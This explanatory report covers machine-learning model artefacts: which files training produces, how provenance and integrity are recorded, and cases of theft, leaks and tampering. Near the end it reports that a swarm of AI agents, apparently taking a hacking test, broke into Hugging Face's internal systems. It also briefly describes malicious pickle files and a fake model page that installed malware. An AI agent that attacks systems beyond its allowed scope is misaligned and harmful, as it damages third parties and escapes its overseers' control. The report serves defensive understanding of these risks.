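# Model artefacts in machine learning: what they are, how their provenance is recorded and who may access them

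## How a model is built and which files the work produces

Machine learning is a way of programming in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The result is a model, a program that takes an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, and computes an output. The model's architecture is the sequence of arithmetic operations it performs. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, and training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the examples in the data. A language model also needs a tokeniser, which cuts text into numbered fragments called tokens. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture, the tokeniser and suitable hardware can run the model.

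Building a model produces many other files. In *Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts*, Schlegel and Sattler (2022) assessed more than 60 systems for managing such files, which include models, datasets, software, configurations, logs and measurements. Engineers call these files artefacts, though they don't all agree on exactly what the term covers. The files matter to anyone who buys, sells or depends on a model. A hospital may want to know whose records were used to train it, and the seller wants to keep competitors from taking the weights.

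An invented firm, whose figures are all illustrative, wants a model that summarises clinic letters. Training one from scratch would cost too much, so the firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset of 40,000 clinic letters. The model has 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) at two bytes each, which makes 16 GB, stored in four files of 4 GB. The firm also has a cleaning script, a configuration file, a tokeniser and a container image, which is a packaged copy of the software environment that fixes the version of the training software. The model's file sizes are realistic. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter Meta model on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, has weight files of 4.98, 5.00, 4.92 and 1.17 GB.

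| Step | Files the firm reads | Files the firm writes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean | Original letters, cleaning script | Cleaned dataset |
| Tokenise | Cleaned dataset, tokeniser | Tokenised dataset |
| Configure | Notes from earlier trials | Configuration file |
| Fine-tune | Downloaded weights, tokenised dataset, configuration file, training code, container image | Checkpoints, logs |
| Evaluate | Checkpoint, tokeniser, letters kept out of training, test script | Scores |
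| Release | Chosen checkpoint, tokeniser | Final weights, architecture file, copy of the tokeniser, documentation |

### One run, step by step

The cleaning script removes duplicates and patients' names from the letters and discards unreadable scans. This produces a new dataset. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), recommends keeping it as a separate dataset with its own record and a link to the original.

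A short cleaning rule can determine most of what a model learns from. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe two models from Swiss public institutions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and publish the data and code along with the weights. To respect websites that had told crawlers to stay away, they compared two rules for filtering MINT-1T, a large collection of web text and images. Either rule would have left ordinary-looking web pages, but keeping only images from domains listed in a database of crawler instructions would have removed roughly 96% of the collection, while excluding the domains that had opted out removed about 2%.

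The next step is tokenisation, which many teams do once, in advance. Xu and colleagues tokenised their images and audio before training and reused the results in later runs. The resulting token files work only with a model that uses the same tokeniser, since the same number can stand for a different fragment in another tokeniser.

The configuration file sets the choices for the run, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the data mixture (the share of each source). The order of the data matters too. Xu and colleagues froze the list of datasets before each stage of training because their software computed its sampling plan from the whole list. Adding a dataset halfway through would have changed the plan, causing the run to repeat some documents and skip others without warning.

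Engineers rarely write the arithmetic of training themselves. Their code calls a framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, which spreads the computation over many processors. These frameworks are large. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) puts the core of Megatron-LM, a framework for very large models, at 93,000 lines and the whole at 269,000. The playbook also describes a subtle bug that its team ran into while building a 3-billion-parameter model. The bug was in tensor parallelism, the technique of splitting a single layer's arithmetic across processors. Such a bug can harm a model even when the data and learning rate are exactly as planned, which is why it makes sense to keep the container image and the framework settings (numerical precision, random seed, file-loading mode) alongside the more obvious files.

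Training can take weeks, and machines sometimes fail, so the training code regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, usually with whatever the software needs to resume. The developer TharunSivamani published one such folder, from a small fine-tuning run, in *phi-2-oasst1*. It holds 336 MB of adapter weights and 671 MB of optimiser state. An adapter is an add-on that some methods train while leaving the original weights unchanged. The optimiser is the part of the software that calculates how to change each weight. Common optimisers keep two running averages per weight, which would explain why the optimiser state is twice the size of the adapter weights. If the invented firm trains all 8 billion weights, the same ratio gives 32 GB of optimiser state beside the 16 GB of weights in every full checkpoint.

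The optimiser state is worth the space it takes up. When Xu and colleagues moved the 70-billion-parameter run to more machines, the normal method of redistributing this state failed, so they redistributed it by hand. Starting the optimiser afresh would have disrupted the run. On large clusters, a checkpoint may be split into fragments. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel* explains that each processor can write its own fragment of the weights and optimiser state, or the software can gather the weights into a consolidated set that ordinary tools load directly.

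Fine-tuning usually takes several rounds. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released a checkpoint from each of six stages: pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, a second round weighted towards science and reasoning, an extension to longer texts, training on example conversations, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Each stage after the first started from the previous stage's checkpoint. The firm's own fine-tuning adds one more stage to a series like this, in which somebody else carried out all the earlier stages.

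Evaluation tests a checkpoint on a set of letters that were not used in training and records the scores. It need not change the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, defines a stage as an identifiable step that makes a substantive change to the model (reproduced in *What Carries Forward?*, 2026). By that definition, a test alone is not a stage. But Chaudhuri and colleagues note that people's ratings of a model's answers become training data if they are then used in training, so a malicious rater could change how the model behaves.

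A score can also be an inaccurate measure of the file it belongs to. Xu and colleagues found that converting their checkpoints to the evaluation format had silently dropped a setting for how the model encodes word positions. The converted checkpoints did worse than the originals, and part of the apparent decline came from the conversion.

A release contains few files. swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.1-4B* takes up 7.67 GB, nearly all of it in two weight files. The other files include an index that maps weights to files, a 17.1 MB tokeniser file, a documentation page, and an 834-byte configuration file for loading the model. The release does not include the training data, the optimiser state or the cleaning scripts. Developers may also replace the weights after publication. On the page for the larger *Apertus v1.5 8B*, swiss-ai's developers promise new weights at least twice a year, partly to handle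 requests to delete personal data, and advise users to replace their copies every six months.

### The basic security notions

Security engineers usually describe a file's security in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only permitted people can read the file, and the firm loses it if the clinic letters leak. Integrity means that nobody has altered the file without permission, and an insider who overwrites a few of the weights damages it. Availability means that the file is there when someone needs it. Xu and colleagues lost availability for a while when automatic deletion rules on their supercomputer wiped parts of the tokenised data mid-project, but they could rebuild everything because they still had the preparation scripts.

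A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. It helps verify the file's integrity because any change to the file changes the hash. The page where Twobombs shares *llama31-8B / Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-f16.gguf*, a single 16.1 GB model file, gives a 64-character hash beginning 80945818. Anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. This catches a damaged download but protects less well against an attacker, who may be able to replace both the file and the hash printed next to it.

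A digital signature closes that gap. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key, a secret number known only to the signer, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but not that the model is any good or that the signer had honest data. The person checking must also know whose key it is. Hugging Face let developers sign uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing keys takes a lot of work. Newer signing schemes do much of that work for them.

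Controlling access involves two further checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that person may do. To download swiss-ai's 8-billion-parameter model, a user first logs in to an account. This is weak authentication, because the developers receive only a username and an email address. The user then accepts the licence and the usage policy, and the site authorises the download. Authorisation is more specific at the invented firm, where a tester may have permission to run the fine-tuned model but not to read the letters or replace the weights.

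### Provenance, versioning, inventory and reproducibility

People often confuse versioning, inventory, reproducibility and provenance. Versioning gives each state of a file its own identifier, so the firm can, for example, restore the cleaning script from before last week's edit. An inventory lists what an organisation holds and where, so when someone reports a fault in the downloaded model, the firm can find every server that runs it. Reproducibility is the ability to repeat the work and get the same result. For example, a second engineer might rerun the fine-tuning and get a model with the same scores. Provenance covers where an artefact came from, what was done to it, by whom and when. The provenance of the final weights is that a named engineer made them on a certain day from the downloaded model and the cleaned letters.

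Version control, reproducibility and provenance support one another, but it is easy to have one without another. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a review of how machine-learning systems are run, treats reproducibility as a key benefit of version control and includes how and by whom a model was trained and tested in the model's provenance. If a clinic withdraws the letters used to train a model and the firm deletes them, the firm may know exactly where its weights came from but be unable to make them again.

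Versioning also works only if each identifier keeps referring to the same file. Early users of Apertus 1.5 had to install a modified software library, and swiss-ai tied the instructions to one exact revision of the code. But the container image on the same page has the label "latest", which the developers can move to a new image at any time. AWS's *Data and artifacts lineage tracking*, a guide that Amazon's cloud business now keeps for historical reference, identifies an image by its digest (a hash of its contents) and allows a label only if the organisation ensures each label is unique.

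### Why ordinary source control is not enough

Programmers have for decades used source control systems such as Git to record who changed which lines of code and when. These systems are poorly suited to model files. For Twobombs's 16.1 GB file, Git stores only a 136-byte text pointer, and the weights are kept on a separate server. This arrangement is normal, and SE-ML's *Use Versioning for Data, Model, Configurations and Training Scripts* advises teams to put a link to the data version in the code or configuration, with a unique identifier and a time stamp. Without that link, the firm could not tell which letters its cleaning script had processed, even with a complete history of the script.

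A greater difficulty than size is that the same code can produce a good model or a bad one depending on the data and the settings. In ordinary software, the source code and the tools that compile it largely determine the program. The first training run of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 had problems with both data and settings. Xu and colleagues had set the peak learning rate at twice the earlier model's value because the higher rate had done better in small trials. The text data also lacked its mathematics, its code and its best English web pages, because team members had kept parts of the collection in personal directories without a single list of them, and the launch scripts found only some. The model got worse at handling text. The loss, the usual training measure, eventually recovered, but the test results did not, and the team discarded the run. It is hard to say how much each mistake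 contributed. The same doubling of the learning rate improved the 70-billion-parameter model.

Nobody could have found the missing data by reading the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare a model to a compiled program, but note that an expert can often work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart, whereas a model has billions of numbers and people learn about its behaviour mostly by trying a small fraction of the possible inputs. Testing sometimes reveals traces of the data. Xu and colleagues noticed their model repeating fragments of the instructions that another team had used to generate image captions, which led them to a fault in that dataset that checks on the dataset as a whole had missed. Finding such a trace is luck, though, and a harmful example that affects one rare question may leave nothing for a tester to notice.

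Chaudhuri and colleagues nonetheless think that the methods of software security carry over, with training treated as the build (the step that turns source code into a finished program) and datasets as some of its ingredients. In practice, training is less orderly than a build. Engineers often improvise a series of steps across several systems, and some frameworks let them feed new data or code into a run in progress. Even a complete set of input files can leave out something that happened during training. Near the end of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus run, some of the smaller datasets ran out, and the mixture drifted from the planned proportions. To find out what that model had learned from, an engineer would need the run's log as well as its configuration file.

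## What counts as a model artefact

Suppose a hospital's contract requires the invented firm to protect "all model artefacts". The firm has to know whether the phrase covers the clinic letters, the training logs, or ten lines of code that an engineer pasted into a chat. Published definitions differ on this, mostly because they were written for different purposes.

### Where the definitions part

NATO defines machine-learning model artefacts as "the outputs and supporting resources generated during model development". Its example is a trained network packaged with its architecture, weights and configuration files, which include the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training). The example doesn't include datasets, and the word "generated" makes it unclear whether they count. The firm's cleaned letters are an output of development, but the original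 letters existed before the project began.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sometimes uses the word in a different sense. A note in its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) defines an artefact as "a piece of evidence", such as an attestation (a signed statement) about where a training dataset came from. By that definition, the statement is an artefact but the dataset is not. Elsewhere, the guide uses the word for the products of each stage of training, which is closer to how engineers use it.

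*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes software that checks files for tampering as they load into a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. The paper lists datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and frameworks as the artefacts of a machine-learning supply chain, then narrows the term to datasets and models, which the software checks. The narrower definition is reasonable for that purpose because developers commonly fetch datasets and models from public sites. It would be a poor basis for the hospital's contract, though, because doubling the learning rate in the firm's configuration file would change the resulting model without altering the letters or the downloaded weights.

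Security agencies in eight countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, gave a much wider list in joint guidance issued in March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Software here means any program used during the life of an AI system, including frameworks and their libraries. The agencies wanted organisations to look everywhere a compromise might enter, so they included things that the firm should know about but can't save, copy, version or sign as files, such as the company that runs its cloud servers.

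Two further lists set out what a developer must publish before calling a model open. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 components into three classes. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that works on AI, sets them out as formal requirements in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Class III, the lowest, consists of the architecture, the final weights, the evaluation results and some documentation. Class II adds the evaluation data, supporting tools, and the code for training, testing and running the model. For Class I, a developer must also release the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and the checkpoints from key stages of training. The classes measure how complete a release is, and White and colleagues warn against reading them as degrees of openness. A component under a restrictive licence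 doesn't count towards any class.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in the same year. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, noted that the definition, then still a proposal, took 11 components from the Model Openness Framework. The final version requires a developer to release the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it (with the settings used), and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

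The two lists differ on whether the datasets must be released. LF AI & Data requires them for its top class, whereas the Open Source Initiative accepts a description of any data the developer cannot share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medicine as an example of a field where the law may allow training on data but not sharing it. The invented firm could therefore publish an open-source model and keep every letter private, provided the model it started from also qualified. Critics object that anything less than the full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring the full data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The critics are right about reproducibility, at least in the strict sense, because another hospital with a good description of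 the letters could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients but would get a different model.

Both lists require more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers tried out the definition on existing models. Pythia and OLMo, two research models released with their data and code, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

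### Three tests

In this report, a model artefact is a stored item that is made or used in developing a model and that affects the model or reveals how to reproduce it. Developers deciding what to record and protect need a definition that covers more than datasets and models but includes only things they can store.

The change test is whether altering the item would alter the model, but editing the letters after training does not change existing weights. The reading test is whether reading the item would make it easier to copy or attack the model. The loss test is whether losing the item would prevent the developer from rebuilding the model. These tests match the three security properties of integrity, confidentiality and availability. NIST similarly recommends secure storage for any model element that needs one or more of those properties protected.

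The loss test depends on what counts as a rebuild. NCSC-NZ recommends reproducible builds, in which a user makes the model from its published components and compares hashes or similar checksums to confirm that the result is identical. This standard is hard to meet for a large model. The Open Source Initiative points out that even a model's creators struggle to replicate its training reliably, and LF AI & Data expects its most complete class of release to allow only the "reproduction of a similar model". For most training runs, it is more realistic to count a rebuild as successful if the new model scores about as well as the old one on the same tests.

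| Kind of item | Would changing it change the model? | Would reading it help someone copy or attack the model? | Would losing it prevent a similar rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Starting weights yes, final weights no |
| Checkpoints and optimiser state | Yes, if training resumes from them | Yes | No, but an interrupted run may have to start again |
| Tokeniser | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the starting weights depend on it |
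| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation data | Indirectly, through the choice of checkpoint | Yes | No, but nobody could confirm the result |
| Labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration files | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Notebooks and code snippets | If someone ran the code on the data or model | Often | If they hold the only copy of a step |
| Framework settings | Usually slightly | A little | Rarely, though an exact rebuild needs them |
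| Reward model | Yes, during reinforcement learning | Yes | Often, for that stage |
| System prompt | It changes the outputs but not the weights | Yes | No |
| Training logs | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Access keys | No | Yes, by letting the reader in | No |

### The kinds of item, one by one

Model artefacts include weights and adapters. If the firm lost its final weights but still had everything else, it could pay for the fine-tuning again and get a similar model. Losing the downloaded weights could be worse, because publishers sometimes replace their files, and fine-tuning from a different starting point gives a different result.

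A checkpoint contains weights, so a thief can run it. An early checkpoint may be more useful to an attacker than the final one if the developer added safeguards later. The optimiser state stored with the weights affects every training step after a restart but has no effect on the model once training ends. LF AI & Data still requires publishers to release the final optimiser state, where there is one, in all three classes. The Open Source Initiative mentions it only as something that the parameters might include. The 4-billion-parameter Apertus release described earlier has no optimiser state, so on a literal reading of LF AI & Data's rule it would miss even the lowest class unless its developers had published that file elsewhere.

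The tokeniser is small and easy to overlook, but if someone swapped two entries in it, the model would receive the wrong number for both text fragments. Anyone who stole the weights without the tokeniser would have to find or reconstruct it. LF AI & Data lists tokenisers under supporting libraries and tools, which it mostly recommends rather than requires. But the code for running the model, which is required from Class II upwards, would probably have to include one.

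Training data and its prepared versions pass all three tests. LF AI & Data counts tokenised copies as part of the dataset and asks publishers for both the original and the processed data. A cleaned copy shows which letters the firm kept, which would be hard to work out from the originals if the cleaning script were lost.

Evaluation data counts as a model artefact, even though it isn't used to train the weights, because the firm uses the scores to choose a checkpoint. If someone replaced the difficult test letters with easy ones, the firm might release a worse model. Someone who obtained the letters in advance could also train a model on them and get a misleadingly high score. NCSC-NZ warns that comparing a model's live results with a reference dataset is worthless if an attacker has tampered with the reference data too.

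Labels are the answers attached to training examples. For the firm, they are the summaries that clinicians wrote, one for each letter. LF AI & Data treats labels as metadata within a dataset, but a team that keeps them in a separate file needs to give them their own entry in the inventory. If that file shifted by one row, every letter would be paired with another patient's summary, which would ruin the training even though the letters hadn't changed. The instructions given to the clinicians also matter because they explain why the summaries look as they do. The Open Source Initiative requires developers to describe their labelling procedures even when they can't share the data.

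A configuration file may be only a few hundred bytes long, but it can contain settings that took months of trials to find, and a rival who reads it can skip those trials. Losing it is less serious than losing the data, since an engineer who knows the model well could often guess settings that work nearly as well. *Statement 7*, a rule for government bodies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, lists hyperparameters alongside training data and models as things to bring under version control.

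Notebooks are documents in which engineers write code in blocks, run each block separately and see the results underneath. They are convenient for trying things out, and the firm's cleaning script may well have started in one. LF AI & Data's top class requires all the code used to clean and format the data, which would include a notebook if an engineer did the work there. The saved file usually keeps the results, so if someone displayed 20 letters in a notebook, those letters are usually in the file too. Because an engineer can run blocks out of order or delete one afterwards, the code in the file may also differ from the code that produced the data.

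Framework settings are the hardest to notice because many are defaults that nobody on the team chose. Four PyTorch options show what such settings do.

| PyTorch option | What it alters |
|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(42)` | The starting point for PyTorch's random numbers, which can determine the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples |
| `torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)` | The numerical precision. Many operations run on 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones, which saves time and memory but rounds more coarsely |
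| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | The choice between faster operations and repeatable ones. PyTorch stops with an error where it has no repeatable version |
| `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)` | The file-loading mode. PyTorch accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple kinds of data, and refuses to run other code hidden in the file |

The seed, the precision and the choice of operations can all change the final weights, though usually not by enough for a clinician to notice. The loading mode doesn't change the weights in a benign file, but it affects what a malicious file can do. NCSC-NZ recommends weight-only loading wherever possible because it rarely has significant drawbacks. The framework version also affects this risk. PyTorch made weight-only loading the default in version 2.6, so code that doesn't set the option is safer from that version on than in earlier ones.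 LF AI & Data recommends that publishers list framework versions, but a release could reach the top class without them.

A reward model is a second model that scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Altering it changes what the main model learns to do. A rival who copies it saves the cost of collecting people's ratings, and an attacker can use it to look for bad answers that score well. NIST names reward models among the elements that need secure storage and recommends keeping them separate from the main model and the data. The Model Openness Framework doesn't include reward models among its 17 components, although it requires the code for reinforcement learning from Class II upwards. The invented firm doesn't train a reward model, but the publisher of its starting model may have used one and kept it private.

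A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that accompanies each user's request. The firm's might tell the model to summarise a letter in five sentences and never to guess a dose. The prompt is strictly part of the input, and the firm could rebuild the model without it. But ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, groups system prompts with model configuration and advises developers to log changes to them. The Digital Transformation Agency's rule is broader and requires government bodies to capture the information used to generate a decision, whichever file contains it. It is sensible to count a system prompt as a model artefact if it was used in development. If the firm tested its checkpoints with the prompt in place, for example, the scores depend on the prompt. A prompt that a hospital adds after delivery is part of the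 hospital's own system.

Training logs record what happened during a run. Altering a log afterwards does not change the model, but readers can learn from the log how the loss fell, when the run failed and what the engineers did about it. A log occasionally passes the loss test as well, when it is the only file that shows an event, such as the drift in the data mixture near the end of the large Apertus run. LF AI & Data recommends releasing logs with the training code and requires them for Class I.

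An access key is a secret value that lets a person or program into a server or an online service. It passes the reading test, because someone who finds the key to the firm's storage can copy everything in it. But it is not a model artefact, because it contains no information about the model and the firm can cancel and replace it within minutes. Keys and artefacts often end up in the same file, since engineers paste keys into notebooks and configuration files to save time. NIST recommends continuously monitoring development environments for secrets stored as plain text. The one exception is a key that decrypts the only copy of the letters, because losing it would prevent a rebuild just as losing the letters would.

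### Hard cases

A ten-line snippet pasted into a chat is a stored item, because the chat service keeps a copy. Whether it is an artefact depends on what the code does. If it draws a progress bar, it fails all three tests. If it contains the firm's rule for rejecting unreadable scans, and a colleague copied it into the cleaning script, it is an artefact, because it helped determine the training data and a reader can use it to repeat the step. Its length and informal setting don't matter, except that the firm's inventory probably doesn't cover chats. The chat may also hold the only remaining copy of the original code if somebody later edits the script without saving the old version.

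A random seed is a single number that, on its own, doesn't help anyone copy a model. It passes the change test, though, because changing it changes the weights. An exact rebuild is usually impossible without the seed, but the same seed can give different results with another version of the framework or another type of GPU. This is presumably why an article on SitePoint, a website for web developers, recommends saving the seed, framework version and GPU type together with the hyperparameters. It is simplest to treat the seed as part of the configuration file and protect the file.

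A log of failed experiments is an artefact, even though the failures left no trace in the finished model. It shows competitors which mistakes to avoid, and so reveals something about how to reproduce the successful model. Other teams can learn from the record of the abandoned Apertus run, for instance, to be wary of doubling the learning rate. NATO's wording would cover such a log as an output of development, but the narrower sense that Gan and Ghodsi adopt would not.

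Some developers store a dataset only as a list of web addresses and download the contents when they need them. LF AI & Data accepts such addresses as a form of data, and the list is itself an artefact, but the pages and images belong to other people. Gan and Ghodsi recount a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker can take over an expired domain name and replace the content at the old address. The next person to download the dataset then gets the attacker's material, although the list is unchanged and its hash still matches. The Open Source Initiative notes that public data also degrades as links die, so a developer who kept only the addresses may be unable to rebuild the model a few years later. Developers can detect a substitution by keeping a hash of each downloaded item, but to recover the original they need a stored copy, which the law may not allow. ETSI advises developers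 to record at least the address and time of download, so they can check whether their copy of a page reported as poisoned dates from before or after the attack.

The last case is a technique that a researcher remembers but hasn't written down. She may know that the model improves if training begins with the shortest letters. Telling a rival would help the rival copy the model, and if she left, the firm might be unable to repeat the result. The technique therefore passes the reading test and perhaps the loss test, but it is not an artefact, because nobody has stored it. This is a drawback of the definition, since an algorithmic insight (a technique that materially improves AI systems) can be worth more than many of the files. The restriction is still useful, because the tools for protecting files don't work on memories. Nobody can compute a hash of what a researcher knows or revoke her access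 to it. Once she writes the technique in a notebook or describes it in an email, the note or email is an artefact.

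## Which artefacts need protecting, and against what

Once the invented firm has listed its model artefacts, it has to decide which ones to spend money on protecting. The risks are theft, in which somebody deliberately takes a file; accidental exposure, in which the firm publishes one by mistake; tampering, in which somebody alters one; and loss, in which the firm no longer has a usable copy. Tampering damages integrity and loss damages availability. Theft and accidental exposure both damage confidentiality, but they call for different precautions, because a thief looks for a way round each obstacle, whereas a better default setting can prevent many accidents.

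### Theft

One well-documented theft of AI secrets involved information about data centres and, it seems, no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential details of the data centres where the company trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of this material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the pages to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he was setting up an AI company in China and had told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

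The pages described Google's custom chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. A rival couldn't have used the pages to run Google's models, but might have used them to train its own models more cheaply.

Ding had permission to read the files, so a login screen would not have stopped him. Building entry records would not have exposed him either. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China pitching his company.

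In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out in August for lack of such evidence but upheld the other seven (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too low for a theft he called systematic and brazen.

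Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies, including Ding's own and a start-up programme that had invested in it. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. These penalties may deter other people, but they came years after the uploads and can't undo anything people learned from the pages.

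People can also gain use of a model without taking any files. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, along with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. In a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the story but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems.

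Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account, added that one member of the group worked for Anthropic as a contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services. This information apparently helped outsiders find Anthropic's most restricted model, although few inventories would rate a company's past practices as a secret worth guarding.

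None of these reports mentions copied weights. Access without the weights limits the damage because Anthropic can close a route into its own service, although the group reportedly still had access when Fortune wrote about it on 23 April. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept running the model after Anthropic closed every account.

### Accidental exposure

Anthropic had two accidents of its own that spring. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) revealed in the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. They were in a content management system (software that stores and displays a website's pages) that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and closed off access after Fortune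 told it about the files.

Many of the files were leftover images and banners, and Anthropic said they did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure or customer data. But they also included a draft announcement of Mythos, a model that had not yet been released. According to Fortune (2026), the draft said the company believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. An announcement isn't a model artefact, since nobody uses it to develop the model, but the default setting would also have exposed training data or checkpoints stored in the same way.

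Five days later, it emerged that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files. The released package included a source map, a file that links the compact code that computers run to the more readable version that programmers write. Source maps help programmers find faults, but they can also contain the whole original code.

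The weights stayed private, but the leak exposed the code for the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could learn from it. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the code might also help skilled attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic said that the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it a packaging mistake, not a security breach. That is a fair description of the cause, but a competitor can learn as much from code published by mistake as from stolen code.

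Anthropic couldn't take the code back because, within hours, people had copied all of it to several public repositories, where it quickly gathered tens of thousands of stars and further copies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). An early version of the same tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Nolan also points out that AI coding tools make it much easier to search the internet for files like these, so a company that makes such a mistake probably has less time to correct it than before.

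At the invented firm, the most likely accident is smaller. An engineer emails a notebook to a colleague at another company to show them a chart, and the notebook still contains the 20 clinic letters that someone once displayed in it.

### Tampering

An attacker can change a model by altering the data it learns from or its weights. Changes to the weights are hard to see. Suppose an insider at the firm altered 1,000 of the model's 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, the change would affect 2,000 bytes out of 16 GB. The files would keep their names and sizes, and the model might still summarise almost every letter correctly. Comparing hashes would catch the change only if the firm had recorded the correct ones beforehand and kept them where the insider couldn't edit them.

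Another method is to attack the computer that loads the model rather than the model itself. Many older PyTorch files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so someone who loads a malicious file may run the attacker's program before using the model. Weight-only loading, described earlier, blocks most instructions of this kind. The newer safetensors format avoids them by storing only arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes.

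Neither precaution helps a user who runs a separate program that came with the model. In spring 2026, a fake copy of a small OpenAI privacy tool appeared on Hugging Face with a script that secretly installed an information-stealing program on Windows computers. Checking the hash on the fake page would not have exposed the fraud either, and a user would have needed to know which account belonged to OpenAI.

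An attacker who broke into the hub and replaced other people's models would be a far more serious threat. In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys that let programs use the company's services. At that point, the company was still working out whether the breach had affected customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

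Finding no evidence of tampering is different from verifying that a file is clean. An investigator can verify a package by comparing it with an independent record of what it should contain. Hugging Face builds its own packages, so it presumably has such records. It didn't make most of the models on its site, and for many of them the only reliable record may be a hash or copy that the uploader kept elsewhere. The invented firm could check its starting weights if it had recorded their hashes when it downloaded them.

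The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the agents used. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own, and that they had been taking a test of hacking skills.

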